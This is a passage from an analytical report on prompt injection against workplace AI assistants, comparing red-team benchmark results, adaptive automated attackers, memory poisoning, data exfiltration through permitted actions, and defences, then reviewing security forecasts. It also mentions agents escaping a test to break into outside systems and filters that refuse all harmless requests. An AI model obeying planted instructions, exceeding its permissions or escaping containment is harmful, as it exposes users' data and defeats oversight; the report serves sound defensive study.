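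OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its current internal test, up from 96.23%, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell about eighteenfold. An outside test by the security firm Gray Swan found a smaller, threefold improvement. It estimated the chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests use different measures and different attackers. The attacker in OpenAI's test is GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trains its models against, so Astra had more practice at that test.

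Gray Swan took its attacks from public competitions. In one reported in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. The scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate until the end, so they had not found all the attacks that would work when the competition closed after three weeks.

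These competitions are more independent than a developer's own tests, because outsiders write the attacks and have a reason to succeed. They are not fully independent, though, because the developers helped Gray Swan create the benchmark, along with the UK and US government institutes for AI security.

Anthropic used nearly the same set of attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the one PromptArmor tested. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5. Among the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened when it operated a desktop, where the rate was 4.1%. None succeeded when it used tools such as email through software, which is closer to how Dana's assistant works.

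Fable 5.1 did much better than Astra on Gray Swan's attacks, while Fable 5.2 did slightly worse than Astra on PromptArmor's. The models and safeguards were not identical in the two tests, and the difference in PromptArmor's results may be due to chance. Even so, a company choosing between the two developers might well choose differently depending on which test it relied on.

### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

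Anthropic's document for Fable 5.1 gives very different success rates for the same model:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | What the rate counts | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Desktop use, adaptive attacker | Each attempt | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use, attacks developed on an older model | Each attempt | 2.64% | 0% |
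| Coding, adaptive attacker | Each attempt | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | Each attempt | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts | 95% | 90% |

The last two rows measure the same attacks in different ways. With safeguards on, 12.80% of attempts succeeded, but attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 36 of the 40 scenarios (90%). A vendor could truthfully report either figure as the attack success rate.

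The choice of attacks has an even larger effect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built with 22 models. Just over 60,000 of them, about 3%, broke a policy. The organisers then used the results to build a benchmark whose attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against every agent they tested. The benchmark's rate is so much higher because it draws on what had worked in the competition, while the 3% also counts every attempt that failed.

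A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The Decoder reported that attacks in an earlier version of Gray Swan's test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Anthropic later reported 4.8% and 6.5%, respectively, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and beginning to include answers from older models that take over when a safety classifier blocks a request. The increases therefore do not mean that either model had become weaker.

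Vendors' tests of office work disagree too. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models in 147 attack scenarios covering seven kinds of work in seven industries, and every model failed in most of the scenarios. In FrontierBreach, only a few models failed that often. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, which sells AI safety products, but both tests come from vendors, so a commercial interest in alarming results can't explain the difference. The two firms must have used different attacks, tasks or models, and a company has no obvious way to tell which firm's scenarios are closer to its own.

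The ranking of models can depend on the form of the attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models against direct attacks, both in single messages and in longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives some of the results. Single-message attacks succeeded 64.9% of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro and 18.1% against Gemini 3 Pro, but in conversations the rates were 30.9% and 73.3%. Settings also matter. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%.

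The most reliable comparisons are between two models, or one model with and without a defence, in the same test with the same settings. A percentage from a sales page or a system card means little unless the reader knows who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attackers had and which safeguards were running.

### Attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks consist of attacks written before the newest models existed. A model can score well because it recognises those attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts to its answers. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

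Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, called Shade, on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as practice targets. When Shade attacked Opus 5 in the same scenarios, 2.68% of its attempts succeeded. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%. The model and the scenarios were the same, so the first rate was low largely because the attacker was weak.

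Anthropic considers the stronger test unrealistically harsh, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. This objection is fair for an agent that a company built for itself, but less convincing for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own copy, as ReLeak did with Copilot.

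Results on desktop tasks are more encouraging. VentureBeat reports that in the February desktop test of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the breach rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, which matches 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. In September, Anthropic again used 14 desktop scenarios with 200 attempts at each, and attackers succeeded in only two against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan may have changed the attacker between the tests, but the same kind of test seems to have become much harder to beat. In coding, the improvement disappeared as soon as a better attacker was used, and it would be sensible to expect the same on the desktop until someone has tested it.

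### Unsafe steps behind a safe answer

A test can also miss an attack if it judges only the agent's final answer. Mia and colleagues built an agent whose plans, memories and tool use they could examine as well. They used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried 16 added defences.

In their main jailbreak test, the researchers ran nine attacks on Llama, using 50 harmful requests for each. The attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, worked 76% of the time, and CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code, worked 62% of the time. On a different set of harmful requests with no attack added, the same model gave harmful help only 2.5% of the time. A company therefore learns little about a model's resistance to jailbreaks by checking that it refuses a few obviously harmful requests.

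The team then tried three attacks designed for agents. TRACE targets planning, MINJA targets memory, and AgenticRed evolves jailbreaks automatically. The table shows how often a plan or a memory was unsafe and how often the final answer was harmful. The right-hand columns show the same measures after the team added Self-Eval, a defence in which the model checks its own work for harm.

| Attack | Unsafe step | Harmful answer | Unsafe step with Self-Eval | Harmful answer with Self-Eval |
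|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% of plans | 13% | Not reported | Not reported |
| AgenticRed | 35% of plans | 25% | 26% of plans | 0% |
| TRACE | 91% of plans | 12% | 94% of plans | 0% |
| MINJA | 93% of memories | 17% | 96% of memories | 0% |

Almost every plan the agent made under TRACE was unsafe, but the attack did not increase the number of harmful final answers. The percentages correspond to six harmful answers out of 52, one fewer than without an attack. Self-Eval appears to be a perfect defence when judged by final answers, but the agent still made unsafe plans under TRACE and stored hostile memories under MINJA. The agent also retrieved the planted memory every time, whichever defence was running.

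This can happen because the agent handles a task in stages. It may divide a harmful job into parts that each look harmless, use a tool for one of them, and recognise the problem only when it combines the results. Refusing at that point doesn't undo what the tool did. Dana's assistant might likewise save a stranger's instruction to memory while summarising her mail, and then write an accurate summary. A filter that checked the summary would find nothing wrong, and the instruction would still be in memory the next day.

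The evidence on tools is weaker than that on plans and memory. Mia and colleagues classed 75% of the agent's tool interactions as unsafe when there was no attack, probably because the test consists of harmful requests. The rate was lower under AgenticRed (61%) and TRACE (68%). An unsafe plan also causes no harm if the agent never carries it out. Another model, GPT-5-mini, made these judgements, so some may be mistaken.

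The two models are also far smaller than the ones in FrontierBreach, and the attacker in these tests was the user rather than an outsider who had planted text. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often Copilot would store a hostile memory, but they are a good reason for testers to record every tool call and every change to memory, as well as the model's answer.

### Training the model to resist

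Developers can train a model on examples of injections and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. This protects the model wherever a company uses it and needs no extra software. The improvements in Astra came partly from such training. But the model learns only from the attacks its developer found.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B. They then trained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. But in tests of three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for being vulnerable, the worst result was 19 hijacked tasks for the model trained on PISmith's larger set and 11 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

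A difference of eight tasks could be chance, though the team saw the same pattern in three of its four set-ups. The team attributes the pattern to the tools' tendency to find one trick that works and reword it. Thousands of examples may then teach the model to resist only a few techniques. Vendors who advertise the number of attacks they have tested against may likewise have covered only a few techniques.

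The team's own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, and the model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. Agents trained in the usual way can instead learn to abandon a task whenever something looks suspicious. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

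### Filtering what goes in and out

A filter is a separate program or model that inspects text before the agent reads it, or an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's filters, called probes, check tool results for injected instructions. In the harder coding test, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. They made no difference in the desktop test, where only two of 2,800 attempts had succeeded without them. Anthropic's strongest protection, auto mode, adds a second model that blocks dangerous actions. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the browser test with auto mode on, although the attacks in that test did not adapt to it.

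Filters can easily make an agent less useful. Mia and colleagues measured this with 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous. These are some of their results for Llama:

| Defence | Average success of nine attacks | Most successful attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 76% | 8% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| JBShield | 4% | 20% | 88% |
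| SafeProbing | 5% | 18% | 6% |
| Self-Reminder | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| SmoothLLM | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Prompt Guard stopped every attack by refusing everything, which left the assistant unable to do any work. In the PIPETTE experiment, a similar detector, PromptGuard, discarded any email or document that it flagged. It blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent finished only 16% of its real tasks because the discarded documents contained information it needed.

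SafeProbing has the best balance in the table. It examines the model while it generates an answer, so a company that rents a closed model from a developer can't add it. It also roughly doubled the response time on Qwen, from 72 to 141 seconds. Such a delay can recur each time an agent calls its model, which may happen many times in a single job.

A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing Fable 5.1 seems to have left those users more exposed to prompt injection by outsiders. The safeguard is a classifier that checks for misuse in cybersecurity and passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, it passed on about 64% of requests. All the successful injections were in those requests, and none were in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison may be unfair to Opus 4.8, because the classifier selected which requests it received. Anthropic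 says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Asking the user first

Another approach is to have the agent ask before it does anything with serious consequences. OpenAI gives its agents instructions, called a confirmation policy, to stop for approval before actions such as sending certain messages or buying something. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%.

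Astra gained much less, going from 3.4% to 3.0%, because it was already more careful. Its data leak rate did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). These tests measured how well confirmation prevents an agent's own mistakes, not how well it stops planted attacks. Under OpenAI's policy, the model decides when to ask for confirmation. An email that leads the model to treat an action as routine might also lead it to skip the confirmation.

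Ordinary software can instead require the user's approval, regardless of the model's output. The user then has to notice what is wrong, and flaws in Cursor and Gemini's voice assistant allowed the system to do something other than what the user had approved. Frequent approval requests also take up the time the assistant was supposed to save, and people who see dozens a day tend to stop reading them.

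### Limiting permissions

A company can also limit what the agent can do. Progent, one of the systems Mia and colleagues review, uses written rules about which tools an agent may call and with which inputs, and a program checks every call against them. The agent can give up permissions automatically as a job becomes clearer, but needs approval to gain new ones. If Dana asks for a summary of her mail, the rules could allow the assistant only to read messages, so the stranger's email could not make it send a contract.

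Progent's protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, which is a great advantage over training and filters. But someone has to write good rules, which is difficult for open-ended requests such as "deal with my inbox". It also doesn't stop attacks that need only permitted actions, such as putting a false payment figure in a summary. Mia and colleagues did not include Progent in their experiment, so their results don't measure how many attacks it stops or how much work it prevents.

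AttriGuard is meant to close part of that gap. Before the agent uses a tool, the system replays the step under changed conditions to check whether the user's request or outside text caused the action. This should catch a search that was requested only in the stranger's email. It works less well when the user tells the assistant to follow outside text, for instance by asking it to do whatever the supplier needs. It also takes extra computing time and may block legitimate actions in long tasks with many tools.

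### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL goes further by fixing the permitted steps from the user's request alone. Text from an email can fill in a value, such as a date, but it can't add a step or change where data goes. On AgentDojo, this reduced the share of tasks completed by a modest seven percentage points. The drop is likely to be larger for work in which the next step depends on what an email says, as much of Dana's does.

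CaMeL's design assumes that the user's request is genuine, an assumption that the pre-filled links in Reprompt and SearchLeak broke. CaMeL also needs correct rules about where data may go. Several permitted transfers may add up to a forbidden one, and information can leak indirectly, for example through the order in which an agent performs permitted actions. ZombieAgent used that method to spell out private data with fixed web addresses.

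Memory needs similar protection, because the record of where text came from can be lost when an assistant saves it. SMSR attaches a cryptographic record to each memory so the system can check its source. It then runs the task several times with different memories randomly left out and combines the results, which limits how much any one planted memory can change the outcome. Its designers can prove a limit on the damage if the attacker can't obtain the keys and uses only the kinds of attack they considered. They tested it mainly on invented company scenarios, so it is unclear how well it would work on years of a real employee's notes.

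### Google's continuous hardening

Google combines these defences in Workspace, its suite of office programs. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes a cycle that starts with collecting attacks from Google's own human and automated testers, from outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and from public disclosures. Staff reproduce and catalogue each attack, and software then generates variants.

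Google can respond quickly by changing the rules that block a web address, require confirmation or stop one tool from passing its output to another. Retraining its detection models or training Gemini to ignore planted instructions takes longer. Google then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence.

This is more realistic than repairing each flaw separately, and it should make known attacks and their close variants less useful. It also resembles the process that let the PIPETTE team's agents train on thousands of versions of the same trick. Google tests the defence on generated attacks it kept out of training, but if these are variants of the same catalogued attacks, a good score may mean only that the defence recognises familiar techniques in new words. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often and that ordinary use is no less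 efficient, but gives no success rates from before or after, so customers cannot check the size of the improvement.

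## Published forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Security companies and government agencies regularly publish predictions about the attacks organisations should prepare for, and many now cover workplace AI. Few predictions name both an outcome and a date, so most are hard to check. Most of the forecasters also sell protection against the attacks they predict, which gives them little reason to forecast a decline, though their predictions may still be right.

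The forecasts also tend to mix two kinds of attack. Criminals can use AI as a tool, for instance to find badly configured servers, or they can attack the AI that a company uses, as the stranger does with Dana's assistant. AI-run break-ins will be a serious problem for companies if they become common, but they won't be evidence that planted emails are taking over office assistants.

### What forecasters expect by the end of 2027

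In April 2026, Google predicted that prompt injections on the web would soon grow in scale and sophistication. Late in the year, Fortinet, Kaspersky and TrendAI, the part of Trend Micro that sells AI security to businesses, published outlooks for 2027. Derek Manky, who leads a threat intelligence team at Fortinet, described his firm's outlook, and IT-Online reported the other two. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, also covers a period that has not ended. It uses a fixed set of probability terms to grade its judgements.

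The forecasters mostly don't explain what result would prove them wrong, so the tests in the last column are only suggestions.

| Forecast | Deadline | Evidence offered | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: web injections grow in scale and sophistication | "Near future" | A 32% rise in malicious cases in three months, and falling costs for attackers | Repeating the same scan |
| Fortinet: attackers exploit the legitimate permissions of hijacked agents | 2027 | The authority that companies are giving agents | Confirmed losses through hijacked company agents |
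| Kaspersky: attacks conducted through AI agents become commonplace | 2027 | Open models that can already help with hacking | The share of investigated break-ins in which agents did most of the work |
| TrendAI: criminal markets price compromised systems by their AI access | End of 2027 | Malware that already collects AI credentials | Regular price differences between otherwise similar systems |
| TrendAI: AI use overtakes cryptomining as the commonest way to profit from stolen cloud accounts | 2027 | Early signs in decoy systems | Counts of what thieves do with stolen accounts |
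| NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | 2027 | Classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research | A confirmed attack with no skilled person involved |

Google argues that prompt injection used to be difficult, and that a hijacked assistant often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. It says assistants are now worth attacking because they can do more, and that attacks are becoming easier because attackers have begun to use agents of their own.

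Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives this some support. The firm's detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point links length to indirect injection because text planted in documents or aimed at agents tends to be longer. However, a user can also paste in a long jailbreak. Automated detections can also be badly wrong. In Nakibly and Babo's GitHub scan, human reviewers rejected nearly all the model's attack labels and found no growth in attacks from June to September.

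Manky argues that an agent can be worth attacking even if its software has no flaw, because an attacker who takes it over can use its permissions to steal data or interfere with business processes. ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* similarly expects attackers to move from traditional prompt injection to abusing agents directly, for example to delete systems or run up computing bills. This distinction is a little misleading, since planting text is one of the main ways to make an agent abuse its permissions. Researchers had already done this to Copilot, Rovo and other products, so the uncertainty is about how often criminals will do it, which these forecasts don't quantify.

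Predictions about memory are even vaguer. Manky says companies must consider the "persistent context" that AI systems rely on, but does not predict attacks on it. According to Help Net Security, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, warned that injections can persist across user sessions, but that is a claim about what is possible. eSecurity Planet's *AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats* offers some evidence that attackers may be interested, describing malicious add-on skills that could modify an agent's long-term memory to keep their hold on the agent. A more useful forecast would be that by a certain date, investigators will trace a theft to an instruction that an assistant saved in an earlier session. Such a theft would still be hard to trace if the product kept no log of changes to memory.

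The most detailed forecast about spread between agents is an older one, Trend Micro's *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats*, which gives predictions for 2026. It warned that injections could silently hijack groups of cooperating agents, and that an attacker who compromised the agent directing the others could affect the whole system. One of its examples involves no attacker. A forecasting agent wrongly predicts a surge in demand, and an ordering agent acts on the prediction and buys the stock. An accident like this would confirm that agents rely too much on one another's output, but not that anyone was exploiting this weakness.

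Fortinet predicted in late 2025 that "swarm-based" agents would begin to coordinate tasks semi-autonomously by 2027, according to SecurityBrief UK. Attackers would run these agents themselves, whereas a worm such as Morris II spreads through its victims' AI assistants. The forecast could therefore come true even if no office assistant infects another.

Forecasts of automated attacks are firmer. Kaspersky expects human attackers to set goals and supervise while agents carry out the attacks. It also expects model providers' safeguards to have little effect, because attackers can run open models on consumer hardware with the safeguards removed. TrendAI says criminals have already begun to delegate whole intrusions to agents. It cites a case the FBI reported in November 2026, in which an attacker used a framework called ARTEX to get from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

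Manky is more cautious and argues that progress on individual tasks doesn't yet establish that a fully autonomous attack can work reliably in an unfamiliar environment. All three write mainly about break-ins to company networks. The same kind of automation can search for wording that fools an assistant, as the ReLeak team's agents did, but more network break-ins wouldn't necessarily mean more attacks on assistants.

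### The trade in stolen AI access

TrendAI's prediction about criminal markets has a deadline and an outcome that outsiders could observe. The goods sold would include the keys that programs use to call a model, the cookies that keep a user logged in, and the files that list the services an agent may use. Heute's *Falsches Update könnte riesigen IT-Ausfall auslösen* reports that such credentials could give access to private conversations, uploaded documents and connected company services. A thief who bought Dana's login cookie could ask her assistant for the contract. Attackers would again be typing their own requests, and better separation of instructions from data wouldn't prevent that.

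Some of the evidence concerns gateways, programs that connect a company's applications to several models and store the access keys for them. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that TrendAI found more than 23,000 copies of the LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet. Over 3,000 of them also had the Model Context Protocol enabled, so an attacker who got in might reach company tools and data as well as models. Exposure doesn't mean that an attacker can get in, but TrendAI also found that the official fix for a critical flaw in one widely used gateway was incomplete. Some credential-stealing malware already collects coding assistants' configuration files, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that thieves expect to use or sell those files.

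The forecast builds on an earlier one. ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'* reported that the firm expected more attacks on company cloud and AI systems, partly because criminals could use the computing power to run their own agents. But if Kaspersky is right that attackers can run capable open models on ordinary hardware, they have less reason to pay for stolen computing power. The price of stolen access should then depend on what the victim's assistant can read and do. If criminals mainly want computing power instead, an account with a high spending limit would be worth more than one connected to confidential email.

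TrendAI also expects the market for ordinary network access to weaken. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, TrendAI's director of cybercrime research, Bob McArdle, thinks tools like ARTEX will make getting into a network so easy that the brokers who now sell this access will have to sell something else, which he expects to be higher privileges inside the network. They could also sell AI access, so the two TrendAI forecasts are compatible. McArdle also expects extortionists to threaten to tamper with the AI systems around a company's data. The company could then have working computers and complete backups but be unable to trust its AI assistant's answers.

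### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

By December 2026, the previous round of forecasts could be compared with nearly a full year of events. In announcing its predictions, Trend Micro (2025) had claimed that AI already let criminals run whole campaigns autonomously, from reconnaissance to extortion. BusinessWorld's *Autonomous AI systems to drive cyberattacks in 2026, says Fortinet report* (2025) described Fortinet's predictions, and SiliconANGLE (2025) described Google's. TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) collected others, including those from CIS and the research firm Forrester.

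| Forecast for 2026 | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend Micro: fully automated ransomware that needs minimal human input | Wrong for ransomware in general |
| Trend Micro: compromised agents become a means of attack | Right, though the confirmed scale is small |
| Fortinet: autonomous AI may break in, steal data and deploy ransomware without human oversight | Shown in part |
| CIS: attacks with little or no human involvement become a mainstream threat | Some striking cases, but no good evidence that they are mainstream |
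| Forrester: an agent deployment causes a public breach and employees lose their jobs | Arguable for the breach, unconfirmed for the dismissals |
| Google: prompt injection grows as companies adopt language models | Probably right, from a low base |

Heute reports that TrendAI reviewed its own predictions and judged four of twelve fully confirmed, six partly confirmed and two wrong. Admitting two failures makes the review more credible, but the summary of the original predictions contains 24 points in six groups, so TrendAI must have merged some and left others out. Heute gives only the totals, so it is hard to tell whether TrendAI assessed its bold predictions.

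Some of the developments that TrendAI counts as observed in 2026 were fairly safe predictions, including weaknesses in AI-generated code and new openings for attackers in AI gateways and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. The original predictions already cited a malicious MCP server from 2025 and a finding that AI coding tools produced insecure code 45% of the time. Predicting that known problems will continue can still help a company plan, but a correct prediction of this kind is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict something new.

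The bold prediction about ransomware did badly, and the best evidence comes from TrendAI itself. On November 11, 2026, McArdle told a conference in Dublin that ransomware had been "pretty stagnant and boring" for a couple of years. Gangs had used AI mainly to speed up tasks such as picking out valuable files or handling the opening of a negotiation, while the overall process had stayed the same. He now expects the big change in 2027.

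The prediction about compromised agents was more accurate. TeamPCP used prompt injection against coding assistants, and Nakibly and Babo found attackers writing to named agents on GitHub. These cases also bear out the NCSC's 2025 judgement that attackers would almost certainly exploit AI connected to company systems. But none of this evidence shows how much was lost.

Fortinet's review is harder to assess because the forecast is so broad. Manky writes that developments in 2026 support the firm's expectation that automation and specialisation would help criminals work more efficiently, but almost any year's news would support that. FortiGuard Labs' *Cyberthreat Predictions for 2026* also reviewed the previous round favourably, reporting that many of the developments forecast for 2025 had arrived faster than expected. The much stronger claim that AI might carry out a whole attack without human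 oversight drew the headlines. DQ Channels' *Fortinet cybersecurity prediction warns of AI agents and trusted access threats* notes that Fortinet's newest report doesn't treat fully autonomous attacks as established. To Fortinet's credit, that report also separates what researchers have demonstrated from what criminals are doing.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed scientific review, provided an independent check early in the year. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, AI systems could help at many steps of a cyberattack but couldn't reliably complete a long one alone. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

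That assessment is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into outside systems, which Kaspersky cites as a case of AI accidentally causing an incident. ISACA describes intrusions in which people intervened at only four to six decision points. CIS had predicted that agent-run attacks would be commonplace in 2026, but Kaspersky's forecast that they will become commonplace in 2027 implies that they weren't yet. The OpenAI incident is also the closest match to Forrester's prediction, but only if a test counts as a deployment. Forrester had also predicted dismissals.

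The incident also makes the NCSC's forecast of "unlikely" look less secure. Whether it counts against that forecast depends partly on whether an attack needs a human attacker, since the NCSC was writing about what criminals and states would develop. On the UK government's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25–35%, so one clear case wouldn't prove the judgement unreasonable. Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. At p = 0.3, the score is 0.09 if no such attack occurs and 0.49 if one does. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and averaging over many forecasts shows whether a forecaster does better than that. Nobody can score the security firms' predictions this way unless the firms attach probabilities to them.

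Forecasts about AI-assisted attacks are hard to check because the attacks can go unrecognized. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) argues that such attacks are probably more common than any vendor can prove. That is plausible, since a victim may see only a stolen password and never learn that an agent stole it. But a forecaster could cite unseen attacks to dismiss any contrary evidence, so forecasts need to predict outcomes that somebody can count.

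Forrester's predictions for 2027 are specific. Professional Security reports that one is a data breach caused by a company changing models to save money. This is plausible because smaller models tend to be cheaper, and in Nakibly and Babo's replay only the smallest of five models followed any of the planted instructions. Outsiders could confirm the prediction only if the company disclosed which model it had used before and why it switched.

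### Surveys of adoption and readiness

Forecasts of more attacks on AI depend on companies using more of it. The survey of US state technology chiefs is useful here, and sampling error is a small concern because 51 of them answered, which is most of the people who hold such a post. The survey question is a bigger concern, because when 82% of the chiefs report that employees use generative AI in daily work, that could mean a handful of employees in one state and most of the workforce in another.

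Official findings from Ireland suggest a slower start. NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) combined a survey of public bodies with interviews and found that AI adoption was at an early stage but accelerating. In half the responding organisations, only some staff had access to cloud-based language models. Most planned to expand their use of AI within a year, and a significant number were considering agents. Few had monitoring designed for AI, so an organisation could adopt an agent well before it could detect an attack on that agent.

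Kaspersky's survey of company attitudes found that 74% acknowledge AI's security risks but believe responsible employee behaviour can greatly reduce them. Only 7% consider the risks systemic and impossible to address through staff training alone. A company could reasonably believe both that careful staff help a lot and that training isn't enough, so it might have chosen either answer. The remaining 19% fall into neither group. IT-Online's account of the survey gives no sample size.

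Kaspersky also sells the protection that a company might buy after deciding that training isn't enough, but it is right that training isn't enough against some attacks. Employees can learn not to click on strange links, but ReLeak required only an email and a normal request to Copilot, so training would have done very little to stop it. The outlook's other notable figure, more than 92,000 attacks by May 2026, counts malware and unwanted programs disguised as popular AI tools. It shows that people want those tools enough to download fakes, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

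In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 32% of organisations reported a prompt injection attack, and nearly 62% reported an incident involving faked audio or video. The 32% seems hard to reconcile with the shortage of confirmed victims, unless many respondents were counting blocked attempts, harmless tests or employees who tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Professional Security reports a Cisco figure of 35% for AI-related attacks, a broader category that could include an ordinary phishing email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot. Both companies sell security products, and neither percentage measures how often outsiders hijack assistants.

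CyberEdge Group's *Four in Five IT Security Pros Believe AI May Cost Them Their* (2026) surveyed 1,200 security professionals in 17 countries, who rated companies' own language models as the hardest to secure. Their ratings are good evidence of what worries them, but even with a sample this large, they are weaker evidence of risk because respondents didn't also report what had gone wrong and how they knew.

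Official adoption figures may also miss some of the exposure. eSecurity Planet reports that nearly half of employees who use generative AI do so through personal accounts their employer doesn't manage. A company might carefully restrict its enterprise assistant while its staff paste documents into consumer products, where the relevant flaws are ones like Reprompt and CoSnitch.

### Reasons to expect slower change

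Google argues that falling costs will bring more prompt injection, but criminals will compare it with other ways to break in, which AI is also making cheaper. McArdle expects attackers to compromise anything on the internet that is misconfigured or vulnerable. Where they can do that, writing an email that gets past Copilot's defences may be wasted effort. The NCSC likewise expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, and noted that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days.

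This argument is weaker for a company that patches its servers quickly. If ordinary break-ins become harder there, an AI assistant that reads email from outside the company may be the easiest remaining way in. Prompt injection could spread first among attackers who target well-defended companies, even while most criminals ignore it.

Models have also become harder to hijack. The International AI Safety Report put attackers' success rate at about 50% when they had ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. That would be about 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent. Aikido, a security vendor, says the underlying chart shows a falling but still high success rate across models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The best newer models have done much better in Gray Swan's tests, even though attackers had 15 attempts. The tests differ,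 so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the comparisons of old and new models in the same test also show improvement.

Better models will slow attackers less if many companies use cheap ones, because attackers can look for those companies. In coding tests, apparent gains in resistance have also disappeared against stronger automated attackers. Better models are therefore a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks on the best products, but a weaker reason to expect fewer attempts.

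Companies can also give their assistants less authority. David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the risk left after other precautions. TrendAI's recommendations, as reported by Voice&Data, include giving each tool its own narrow credentials instead of broad cloud access, which companies can do without waiting for a better model. But companies usually buy an agent because it can do more, and Manky describes companies letting agents update records and start transactions. Forecasts about hijacked permissions therefore depend partly on what companies will choose to allow.

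David C warns of a wave of breaches if companies fail to design their applications with prompt injection in mind, but he doesn't say when it would come. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked more than a decade later. On a similar schedule, prompt injection, which was named in 2022, would peak in the 2030s. Faster adoption could bring the peak forward, but few breaches in 2027 would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.
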